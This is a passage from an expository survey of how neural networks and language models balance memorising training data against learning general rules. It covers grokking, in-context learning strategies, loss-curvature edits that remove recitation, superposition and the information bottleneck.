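Wang and colleagues trained their models on half of the 100,000 possible combinations of A, B, C, D and E words. Each combination appeared with each of ten U words in either of two positions, which made a million sentences. No model can average fewer than log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits per sentence on a million equally frequent sentences. The grammar allows twice as many sentences, so memorising which combinations were in the training data can save at most one bit per sentence more than knowing the grammar does. Because the grammar treats all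 combinations alike, any average saving beyond 14.51 bits must come from this memorisation.

Storing the list of combinations takes about 100,000 bits, one yes or no for each combination. Over the whole training set, each bit used to store the grammar shortens the code by about 100,000 bits, while each bit used to store the list shortens it by ten. Under the knapsack account, a model should therefore store the grammar first and add the list only if it has room left.

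### Does memorisation come first?

Morris and colleagues, who used random strings to measure a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models on sets of 64-token web passages and compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. If the smaller model needed fewer bits than the reference model to encode a training passage, they counted the difference as memorised. As the sets grew, the amount memorised rose and then fell. The loss on unseen text began to improve only once a set held more information than the model's capacity, at around 100,000 passages.

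Morris and colleagues conclude that models memorise until they are full before they begin to generalise. One explanation they offer is that a full model has to save room by sharing information between passages. With the largest training sets, the models completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, so those completions came from general patterns rather than memory.

Wang and colleagues instead followed individual models through a million training steps. They compared the code length of training sentences with that of sentences built from the other half of the combinations, which the models never saw. Early in training, both code lengths fell together towards 20.93 bits, so the models were learning the grammar without memorising sentences first. Later results depended on model size. The smallest model, whose word vectors had eight numbers, stayed close to 20.93 bits on both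 kinds of sentence. In the larger two, with vectors of 32 and 64 numbers, the codes for training sentences became shorter than the grammar alone allows, while those for unseen sentences became longer. By the end, an average unseen sentence had a longer code than 88% of training sentences in the middle model and nearly all of them in the largest. The pattern was the same when the experiment was repeated with different random choices.

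Capacity explains these differences well. Judging by their dimensions, the models have roughly 2,000, 29,000 and 200,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could hold about 7,000, 100,000 and 750,000 bits. The list of combinations takes about 100,000 bits, so the smallest model had no room for it, the middle one had barely enough, and the largest had plenty.

Both sets of results can be true because the studies varied different things. Morris and colleagues varied the amount of data, and each point on their curves is a separate model after long training, so "until full" refers to a quantity of data, not a moment during training. Wang and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the training time. Stored as a plain list, their million sentences would take 35 million bits, nearly 50 times the capacity of their largest model, so the account by Morris and colleagues predicts a general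 solution here too. The results do rule out the stronger claim that every model must fill up during training before it can generalise.

It is unclear how far the late memorisation carries over to real pretraining. The models trained on the same sentences 128 times, while a large language model trains on most of its text about once. The late stage may therefore affect only text that appears many times.

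A second experiment by Wang and colleagues shows late memorisation narrowing a rule. In another artificial language, words of category M were always followed by words of category N, and words of category P by words of category Q. The researchers averaged the vectors of all M words and of all P words, then tested models on artificial vectors along the line between the two averages. By step 300, their largest model predicted N words from vectors near the M average and Q words from vectors near the P average, with a smooth change in between. By step 76,000 this pattern had weakened. Later, the model gave N words a very low probability even at the M average itself, although it still predicted them well after real M words. The rule no longer covered the whole region around the M words and worked only for the words themselves.

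### Grokking

On some tasks, a network memorises its training examples before it learns the general rule. The standard example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where the network has to give the hour that comes b hours after hour a. There are 113² = 12,769 such questions, and the network trains on some of them. It soon answers all the training questions correctly but fails on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen questions jumps to 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

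Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the jump to competition between two circuits, meaning parts of a network that each compute an answer. One circuit memorises the training examples, and the other computes the general rule. Both contribute to the logits, the scores that the network turns into probabilities. Larger logits for the right answers make the network more confident and lower its loss, but they usually require larger weights. Many training runs discourage large weights through weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss:

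total loss = prediction loss + (α/2)·‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. In this account, the memorising circuit forms quickly, and the general circuit forms slowly but is more efficient. Once both exist, gradient descent can lower the total loss further by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. Accuracy on unseen questions jumps when the general circuit begins to dominate.

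Varma and colleagues reproduced the delay in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit. The strength of each table was the product of two trainable weights, so it grew slowly at first, as in the linear network of Saxe and colleagues. The loss on unseen cases never fell when they made the general table less efficient than the memorised one, and the delay disappeared when both tables grew at the same speed.

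Memorising becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, much as a list gets longer with each entry while a rule stays the same length. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same logits as the training set grew. Networks that used the general algorithm needed weights of the same size for any number of examples. There should therefore be a critical number of examples at which the memorising circuit and the general one are equally efficient.

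This led Varma and colleagues to predict that a network could also lose a rule. They trained networks on all the questions until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training on only a small part of the same data. When that part contained fewer than a certain number of examples, accuracy on the other questions fell sharply to near zero. The strength of weight decay did not change this number, as the theory also predicted. They then trained 200 new networks on slightly more examples than their estimate of this number. In at least six of these, accuracy rose late and only partway, which suggests that the two circuits were about equally strong.

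The main weakness of the explanation is that it relies on weight decay, while grokking also occurs without it, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar effect. They also expect sharp jumps only when there are no partial solutions between a quickly learned list and a slowly learned rule. A language model can learn many partial solutions, so most of its improvement should be more gradual.

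### Why large models grok and small ones may not

The rule eventually replaces memorisation because it is more efficient, but whether it appears after a delay depends on how fast the model learns the rule and how fast it memorises. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures these two speeds separately, using division on a clock with a prime number of hours. For each size of transformer, it compares how long it takes to learn the rule from half of the questions with how long it takes to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information.

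With 113 hours, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, enough to fill a model with about 55,000 parameters at the study's measured capacity of 0.78 bits per parameter. Spare capacity is not enough to cause grokking. Models with somewhat more than 55,000 parameters learned the rule with no delay, because they could find it faster than they could memorise the answers.

Larger models memorise much faster. Memorisation time depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of a model's capacity that the data would fill, and roughly followed

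12.07 × e^(11.1·f) passes through the data.

Data that fill half of a model's capacity take about 3,000 passes to memorise, while data that fill a tenth take about 37. As models grew, the time to learn the rule also fell, but less steeply than the time to memorise the data. Above a certain size, models memorised the data faster than they learned the rule, and a delay appeared between the two.

Ranking ten clocks by the model size at which the two times were equal gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988. However, the first size was typically 48% too high as an estimate of the second, and the error changed with the training settings. Fitted curves for the two times also predicted that no model would grok consistently on clocks with more than about 168 hours, because the larger number of questions makes memorisation too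 slow. The observed limit was higher. Some model sizes still showed a delay in all ten runs with 173, 181 and 191 hours, but none did with 193, 197 or 199.

This result also fits the findings of Wang and colleagues. Gradient descent finds their grammar easily because every sentence gives evidence about the categories of its words. Their models learned the grammar long before they could memorise the combinations, including the largest model, which had room for both.

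### Delayed rules in ordinary pretraining

Grokking is harder to detect in a language model, which doesn't train repeatedly on a fixed set of questions. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that pretraining passes over most text only once, so the loss may already be low on passages the model has never seen. The usual sign of grokking, a gap between perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy, may therefore never appear.

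In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar delay in how models learn grammar. They pretrained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they tested whether the models gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. They divided the test pairs by whether the phrase containing the grammatical difference appeared word for word in the training text.

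For five of the six kinds of grammar that met the selection criteria, the models reached 80% accuracy on pairs with phrases from the training text before they reached it on pairs with unseen phrases. Splitting the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such large delays. Most of the drop in code length for the unseen phrases also happened during the delay. The sixth kind, a form of agreement between nouns and words such as "this" or "these", showed no delay, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

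The delay is weaker evidence of memorisation than it may seem. Phrases that occur word for word in web text probably contain more common words, so a model could find them easier without having memorised them. The researchers also counted a phrase as seen if it appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, even if the model had reached 80% before it appeared. Their random divisions don't separate the effect of seeing a phrase from the effect of common words.

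### How many tasks it takes to learn a method

The same choice between a list and a rule arises for whole tasks. A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. It could do this by recognising which of its stored tasks the examples come from, or by using a general method that also works for new tasks.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this choice in a setting where they could calculate the best predictions for each strategy. A task is a hidden vector **w** of eight numbers. The transformer sees up to 16 pairs (**x**, y), where y = **w**·**x** plus random noise, and has to predict each y from the earlier pairs. The researchers drew M vectors before training and trained the model only on those tasks.

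The best strategy for the training tasks is a list. It stores all M vectors, gives each a weight according to how well it fits the earlier pairs, and averages them:

**w**_list = Σᵢ cᵢ·**w**ᵢ, with cᵢ proportional to exp[−Σⱼ (yⱼ − **w**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ)² / 2σ²]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The best strategy for arbitrary new tasks is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the vector directly from the pairs:

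**w**_rule = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**

X contains the earlier inputs, **y** contains their answers, and I is the identity matrix. Storing the list takes 8M numbers, while the formula stays the same for any number of tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's predictions closely matched the list, and it did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. More training moved the predictions towards the list when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, but towards ridge regression above that threshold, even though the list would have given a lower training loss there.

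A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold, but made the predictions worse. Doubling the length of the vectors from eight numbers to 16, and then to 32, only about doubled the threshold each time, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with length. Below the threshold, the smaller model first approached ridge regression and then drifted towards the list. Wang and colleagues later found the same order with sentences.

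Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, put the effects of more tasks and more training into one formula. They treat the model's prediction as a mixture of the two strategies, in which the list has a share of 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ln 2·(K_list^β − K_rule^β).

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the list's loss is than the rule's on the training tasks. K_list and K_rule are the complexities of the two strategies, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data needed to carry them out. The constants α, β and γ are fitted. Early in training, N is small, so the rule has the advantage because it is simpler. With more training, the list's lower loss eventually outweighs its greater complexity. Adding tasks makes the list longer and usually reduces its advantage in loss, so the model keeps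 using the rule for longer.

Solving the formula gives the amount of training at which the list overtakes the rule. This amount is proportional to the ratio of the difference in complexity to ΔL, with the whole ratio raised to the power 1/(1−α). If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the difference in complexity would mean that the list overtook the rule after four times as much training. With only three fitted constants, the formula predicted the transformers' behaviour very closely in three kinds of task, including the regression task. Wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity and moved to the list sooner.

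Given these results, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found may mark the point where a drift towards the list becomes too slow to notice in an ordinary training run. In a related task, predicting draws from an urn, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift of this kind even with many tasks. If there are so many tasks that the two strategies make nearly the same predictions, the drift might never finish. But the formula doesn't cover grokking, because it has no term for how long gradient descent takes to find each strategy.

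### Rare words that appear in clusters

Some statistical properties of ordinary text can lead a model to learn from its input, even though nobody designs the text as a series of regression tasks. One is burstiness, the tendency of a word, such as an unusual surname, to appear several times in one document and hardly at all in most others. Another is the long tail, meaning that a few words are very common and a huge number are rare. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank^a, where a is about 1 in natural languages.

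*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested these properties with handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then a ninth character for the transformer to label. In bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label, so the model could copy it. The model could also store labels in its weights, because each character kept the same label throughout training.

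Two tests distinguished reading labels from the sequence from recalling them from the weights. The first used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the model had to read the labels from the sequence. The second used familiar characters that had not appeared earlier in the sequence, so the model had to rely on its weights. More bursty sequences improved results on the first test and worsened them on the second. Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. With more characters, the model has more labels to memorise and fewer chances to learn each one, but copying a label from the sequence works for any character.

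When all characters were equally frequent, the models learned one strategy at the expense of the other. When frequencies followed Zipf's law with a equal to 1, a single model did well at both. It stored the labels of the ten most common characters and copied the labels of rare ones, which it never memorised. The best value of a may depend on the training set-up, so its match with natural language could be a coincidence. Recurrent networks of the same size never learned to copy from the sequence, so the data alone were not enough to produce copying.

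*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies induction heads, attention mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. It measures burstiness by how often a token reappears in the same context and how reliably the same token follows it again. The paper suggests that induction heads need the first measure to be at least about 0.1 to 0.2 and the second at least about 0.1 to 0.15. These thresholds are speculative because they come from a context length at which the heads formed weakly or not at all. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reviews further experiments in which in-context learning came much later, or never, when the data lacked properties such as burstiness and many rare tokens.

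In some of Chan and colleagues' runs, copying appeared early and then weakened as the model stored the labels in its weights. The regression experiments showed the same shift from a general method to a memorised list. Text with a very long tail of rare words should slow this shift, because training keeps introducing words that have hardly appeared before.

### Documents with answers and documents with methods

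For large language models trained on real text, researchers can study which documents a model's answers depend on. If the model has memorised the answers, the documents that contain them should matter most, whereas if it uses a rule, it should depend on documents that show the method, and on much the same ones for every question of that kind.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each answer. Influence estimates how much the probability of the answer would change if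 a document had slightly more weight in training. It is calculated from the gradients of the answer and the document, without retraining the model.

| Questions whose answer appears in the 500 most influential documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The factual figure is probably lower for the larger model because it was asked more obscure questions, such as what year a particular library opened. The answers to many reasoning steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, including steps from 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents containing them had little influence.

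The documents that influenced reasoning answers most often showed a method. An explanation of how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or code, appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the others in a similar way, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions showed no such correlation. Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the information in the answer.

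The 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining data, so they may not include the most important documents for a reasoning question. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the documents they found were clearly relevant and similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly lacked the correlation. The estimates also ignore the attention weights and the effect of fine-tuning. The correlation held within one kind of calculation but generally not between different kinds, so the study provides evidence for separate methods, not for a general ability to reason.

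Later studies tested the role of methods more directly by changing the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trains models on sequences generated by simple algorithms and finds that different kinds of sequence improve different reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses such data as a warm-up before ordinary pretraining on language, code or mathematics, and reports that this improves the later training. The sequences contain no facts about the world, so any benefit must come from the procedures the models learned.

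## Where general and specific material sits in the weights

A method for calculating slopes helps with every slope question, while the year a particular library opened helps with very few questions of any kind. The weights that hold the method should therefore matter for many inputs, and the weights that hold the year should matter for hardly any. Researchers can test this by changing some of the weights and seeing which predictions get worse.

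### Steep and flat directions

When training ends, the loss lies near the bottom of a valley, where small changes to the weights mostly raise it. How much it rises depends on the direction, meaning the particular combination of weight changes. For a step of length ε, the rise is about

½ · c · ε²

where c is the loss curvature in that direction. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.04 nats if c is 8, but by only 0.0001 if c is 0.02.

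Earlier research linked memorised examples with high curvature, because a slight change to the relevant weights spoils an exact recitation and sharply raises the loss on that example. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that when curvature is averaged over a large body of text, the directions in the weights used for recitation are flatter than those used across many passages. Suppose a model uses one direction only to recite a single passage out of 10,000. If the curvature is 50 for that passage and zero for the others, the average is 0.005. Another direction, which the model uses for punctuation in every passage, might have a curvature of only 2 each time, but its average is also 2, which is 400 times higher.

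Research on image generators also finds that curvature is more informative about a whole dataset than about single examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how sharply the loss curves as the input changes, rather than as the weights change. The curvature for training images diverges from the curvature for unseen images as a model starts to memorise, but the value for one image doesn't indicate how many copies of it were in the training set.

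### Removing what few inputs use

Merullo and colleagues used average curvature to take apart OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They worked on its feed-forward matrices, which process each position in the text separately. Such a matrix W turns an incoming vector **a** into an outgoing vector W**a**. On about 20 million tokens of text, the researchers recorded the incoming vectors and the gradients **g**, which measure how the loss responds to the outgoing vectors. K-FAC, an existing method for estimating curvature, needs only two averages of these:

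A = E[**aa**ᵀ] and G = E[**gg**ᵀ].

The eigenvectors **v**ⱼ of A are directions of incoming activity, and the eigenvalue μⱼ measures how much activity runs along each one. The eigenvectors **u**ᵢ of G are directions of output, and λᵢ measures how strongly the loss responds to each. Together they split the matrix into components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ **u**ᵢ**v**ⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = **u**ᵢᵀW**v**ⱼ.

The estimated curvature for a component is λᵢμⱼ, which is high only if inputs often use the component and the loss depends on its output. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by this product, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total estimated curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this in two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

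To test recitation, they collected 1,000 training passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, could produce the next 48 exactly. They used half of these to tune the edit and the other half to test it. They also tested the model on the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations, which they had not used for tuning. The table gives scores in percent before and after the edit.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
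|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a given text (BoolQ) | 86.3 | 85.4 | 99% |
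| Logical expressions with "and", "or" and "not" | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The model lost nearly all of its ability to recite memorized text, a third or more of its arithmetic ability, and up to a quarter of the facts it had to recall from memory. It could still find answers in a text and apply logical rules. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase of about a quarter of a bit per token, so the removed components had also helped somewhat in predicting ordinary text.

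An experiment with image classifiers gave a similar result. Researchers gave random labels to 10% of a set of photographs and trained a network on the whole set. The network could learn the random labels only by memorising each one, so the researchers knew exactly what it had memorised. Removing the low-curvature components cut its recall of the wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. It then gave the true label for 66.5% of these photographs, up from 10.5%, and became more accurate on new ones. The general rule must already have been in the weights, but the memorised labels overrode it.

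Merullo and colleagues also tried choosing components by size, which requires no data, instead of by average curvature, and removing the smallest ones from a matrix. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing them suppressed recitation about as well as the curvature method did, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity. The curvature method did better on quotations only in a 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7% of them, compared with 39.6% for the size method. Both methods needed known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

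### Why arithmetic suffers

In one GSM8K problem, three towns have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word and found all three numbers, but gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. The damage also seems specific to calculation in other tests. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, the maths score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at 26%.

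One explanation is that a model of this size has memorised many sums. Another is that it calculates them with a precise mechanism that it rarely uses for anything else. In either case, the components would have low average curvature, so the edit can't show which explanation is right. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this. They also don't claim to have erased the memorised passages, since other studies have found that removed material tends to return after a little further training.

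Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on which person runs a given company, but changed by only a few points on a country's largest city. The ranking of these relations from rare to common is approximate. It comes from a different OLMo model and is based on how orderly the model's representation of each relation is, which tends to go with frequency. Still, the result suggests that a fact's frequency affects how a model stores it, not just whether it does, and superposition offers a geometric explanation.

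### Three features in two dimensions

A transformer represents each position in the text by a vector, which in a large model has several thousand numbers. A feature is anything the vector can indicate, such as the identity of a word or the topic of the text, and many features correspond to directions in the vector space. A space of vectors with m numbers can have at most m directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network represents more than m features by using directions that aren't all at right angles, so the features interfere with each other.

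In two dimensions, for example, three features can point in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read off a feature, the network multiplies the current vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are the interference, and a network that sets negative values to zero removes them. If the first and second features are both present, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network detects the right features, but at half strength. If all three are present, their vectors cancel to (0, 0), and all three readings are 0.

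Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. If each of the three is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.03%. The interference also weakens as vectors get longer. For ν directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap (the reading one feature causes in another, ignoring its sign) is at least

√[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))].

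This gives 0.5 for three features in two dimensions. When features far outnumber dimensions, the value approaches 1/√m, or about 0.016 for a vector with 4,096 numbers.

The number of available directions hardly limits how many features a model can store. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, and that the next layer can still read them by simple multiplication. The limit of a few bits per parameter still applies, because the weights also have to record which direction represents each feature and what follows from that feature.

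### Rare features get worse directions

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how a network divides this space between common and rare features. Their small network receives a list of up to 10,240 features, most of them absent, squeezes the list into a vector of m numbers and tries to restore it:

**h** = Wᵀ**x** and **y** = ReLU(W**h** + **b**).

Here **x** is the list, **y** is the restored version, and each row of W is the direction for one feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and **b** shifts the readings slightly. The loss is the squared difference between **y** and **x**.

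The researchers controlled how much superposition the network used by changing the weight decay. With strong weight decay, the network gave each of the roughly m most frequent features a clean direction and dropped the rest, so its loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred. This is the all-or-nothing storage of the quantization model. When a training term instead pushed every direction towards a length of 1, the network represented all the features, though unequally. The roughly m²/2 most frequent features had long vectors with overlaps close to the minimum, while the others had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. In some networks, the rare features' directions were almost identical, so the network could hardly distinguish them.

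As long as the frequencies weren't too unequal, the loss in this second case fell in proportion to 1/m, as the squared overlaps do. To test whether language models behave the same way, Liu and colleagues examined the output matrices, which have one row for each token in the vocabulary, of four families of models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a clearly non-zero row, although there were far more tokens than dimensions, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91.

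Smith and colleagues assumed that a model stores rare facts faintly, whereas on the knapsack account it leaves them out. The small network does either, depending on how strongly training penalises large weights. The evidence from language models favours faint storage, but it concerns tokens rather than facts. A model regularly has to produce every token in its vocabulary, while no part of the network is set aside for a rare fact, such as one about a village. The small network has no transformer layers, and wider language models usually have more of them, so some of the measured fall in loss probably comes from better processing of the text rather than lower interference.

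### The information bottleneck

Superposition describes how features share a vector, but not which features are worth keeping. Under the information bottleneck, a theory from around 2000, an ideal representation keeps what helps with a particular goal and drops everything else. Conklin (2026), in *i am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of the giant clam, whose visual system sorts the world into movement and no movement, which is all it needs to shut in time.

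For a language model, let X be the preceding text, Y the following text and Z the vector computed at the current position. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that knowing Z saves in describing X. The best representation minimises

I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z),

where β sets how much each bit about the following text is worth. At the optimum, every bit Z holds about the past is also a bit about the future, so I(X;Z) equals I(Y;Z), at least until Z contains everything the past reveals about the future. Whether an earlier paragraph had a double space in it, for example, would be gone from Z if that has no bearing on the words to come.

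In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky predicted that neural networks approach this optimum in two phases, first gaining information about the answers and then discarding irrelevant information about the inputs. They expected the second phase to make networks generalise. Tishby and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv saw both phases in small networks that classified handwritten digits. In 2019, however, Andrew Saxe and others showed that the second phase can depend on which nonlinear function a network uses, and Ziv Goldfeld and others found that networks can generalise without it.

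Conklin and colleagues, who describe pretraining as lossy compression, looked for the two phases in language models. They measured both quantities at training checkpoints, using 10,000 samples of web text. In OLMo 2 7B, information about the following text rose first. Once the loss began to level off, information about the preceding text fell, and the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) moved towards 1. A 32-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

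The OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase, but then wavered and slowly moved away from the optimum. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, also failed to approach it. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters compressed better than the one with 6.9 billion. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo 2 model. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the smaller Pythia model had so little data that it could compress it, and that the larger one was still in its first phase when training stopped.

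### Does better compression mean better models?

Across 47 finished models from six families, Conklin and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.52 between the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) and average scores on six benchmarks. Information about the current token alone had a correlation of −0.38 with the scores, so better models tended to keep less of it. Information about the following token had almost no correlation with them (0.08). The ratio predicted results in maths, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not on IFEval, where the correlation was only 0.07. IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions such as word limits.

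The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with preference information, which measures how well a model's vectors distinguish answers that people preferred from answers they rejected. Post-training increased preference information in the Llama models and Gemma 3, but not consistently in earlier Gemma models. People often prefer an answer because it is correct, so this measure may partly reflect the ability it seems to predict.

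These correlations don't show whether compression causes generalisation, because better data or longer training could improve both the ratio and the benchmark scores. SmolLM2 is competitive for its size but never came near the optimum, which supports the objection that networks can generalise without the second phase.

The estimates also cover only a narrow part of what a model represents. Most word sequences are too rare to count, so Conklin and colleagues considered at most four tokens of context. Even at four tokens, the data were so sparse that some models appeared to beat the theoretical limit. They could not feasibly calculate the true limit for the largest vocabularies, so they assumed it is a straight line. Their method records only the direction of each vector, not its length, which may encode word frequency. A model close to the optimum on this measure represents nearby words efficiently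 but may still store facts or methods inefficiently.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can produce perfect output without learning the rule behind it. The paper calls such a network's representation fractured if several unconnected mechanisms handle the same concept, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. The ideal is a unified, factored representation, in which each concept has a single mechanism that works independently of the others.

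Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 variations at a time. A small neural network drew each picture by taking the coordinates of each pixel and returning that pixel's colour. One line of breeding led to a symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network of the same shape, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, until the two pictures looked identical.

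Because each network's input is a position in the picture, the researchers could display the activity of every neuron as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' images were irregular patchworks, and only the output was symmetrical. Changing single weights in the bred network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changing single weights in the trained network distorted the whole picture. Two other pictures gave similar results.

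Breeding produced symmetry long before it produced the skull, so later changes could build on it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing favored a symmetrical mechanism because both networks have practically the same loss. The example also shows that a short description is not necessarily a good representation. Kumar and colleagues note that even the most compact network for the skull might not control the jaw separately, since nothing in a single picture shows the jaw moving.

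A language model trains on trillions of varied examples instead of one picture, so it may be under much more pressure to replace a list of cases with a rule. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified mechanism. Their evidence from language models is mostly indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 10 animals when given 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence. Each test had only three attempts, and the word task is harder in itself because a replacement that breaks the grammar makes the next words less likely.

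GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. It may have learned one procedure for counting anything, or it may have separate procedures for more kinds of object. Both would produce the same correct answers, so studies of a network's internal workings are better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite several that found collections of narrow rules. One model trained on the board game Othello tracked the board partly with rules for particular squares, and language models did arithmetic with rules that apply only to certain ranges of numbers. If arithmetic consists of many such rules, each would have low average curvature, which would explain why arithmetic performance fell so much in the experiment by Merullo and colleagues.

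Evidence also suggests that ordinary training favours factored representations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trains transformers on artificial sequences produced by several independent processes. Ten independent yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, but a network that treats them separately needs only ten directions. The transformers represented the processes separately, in directions at right angles to each other, even when they had ample room for every combination. When the processes were not independent, the models still started by representing them separately and only later added dimensions to correct the errors.

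This contradicts the idea that next-token training generally entangles what should be separate. It does not settle whether a model uses one mechanism for the same concept in different contexts, such as counting pencils and counting geese. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which takes up the hypothesis of Kumar and colleagues, again draws on Picbreeder networks for evidence of unified, factored representations.

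## Facts that are stored but hard to recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even though the fact is stored in its weights. Results from Calderon and colleagues, who devised the test with the Boardwalk question, suggest that when the largest models get a Wikipedia fact wrong, they have usually stored it.

### Five profiles for 2,150 facts

Calderon and colleagues asked their four questions without the passage twice, once with reasoning and once without. Together with the encoding test, the results give five profiles:

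| Profile | Supplies the fact in its passage | Answers the four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with reasoning |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning |
| Encoding failure | No | No |

Direct recall corresponds to broad storage, while recall with thinking and recall failure are both weak storage.

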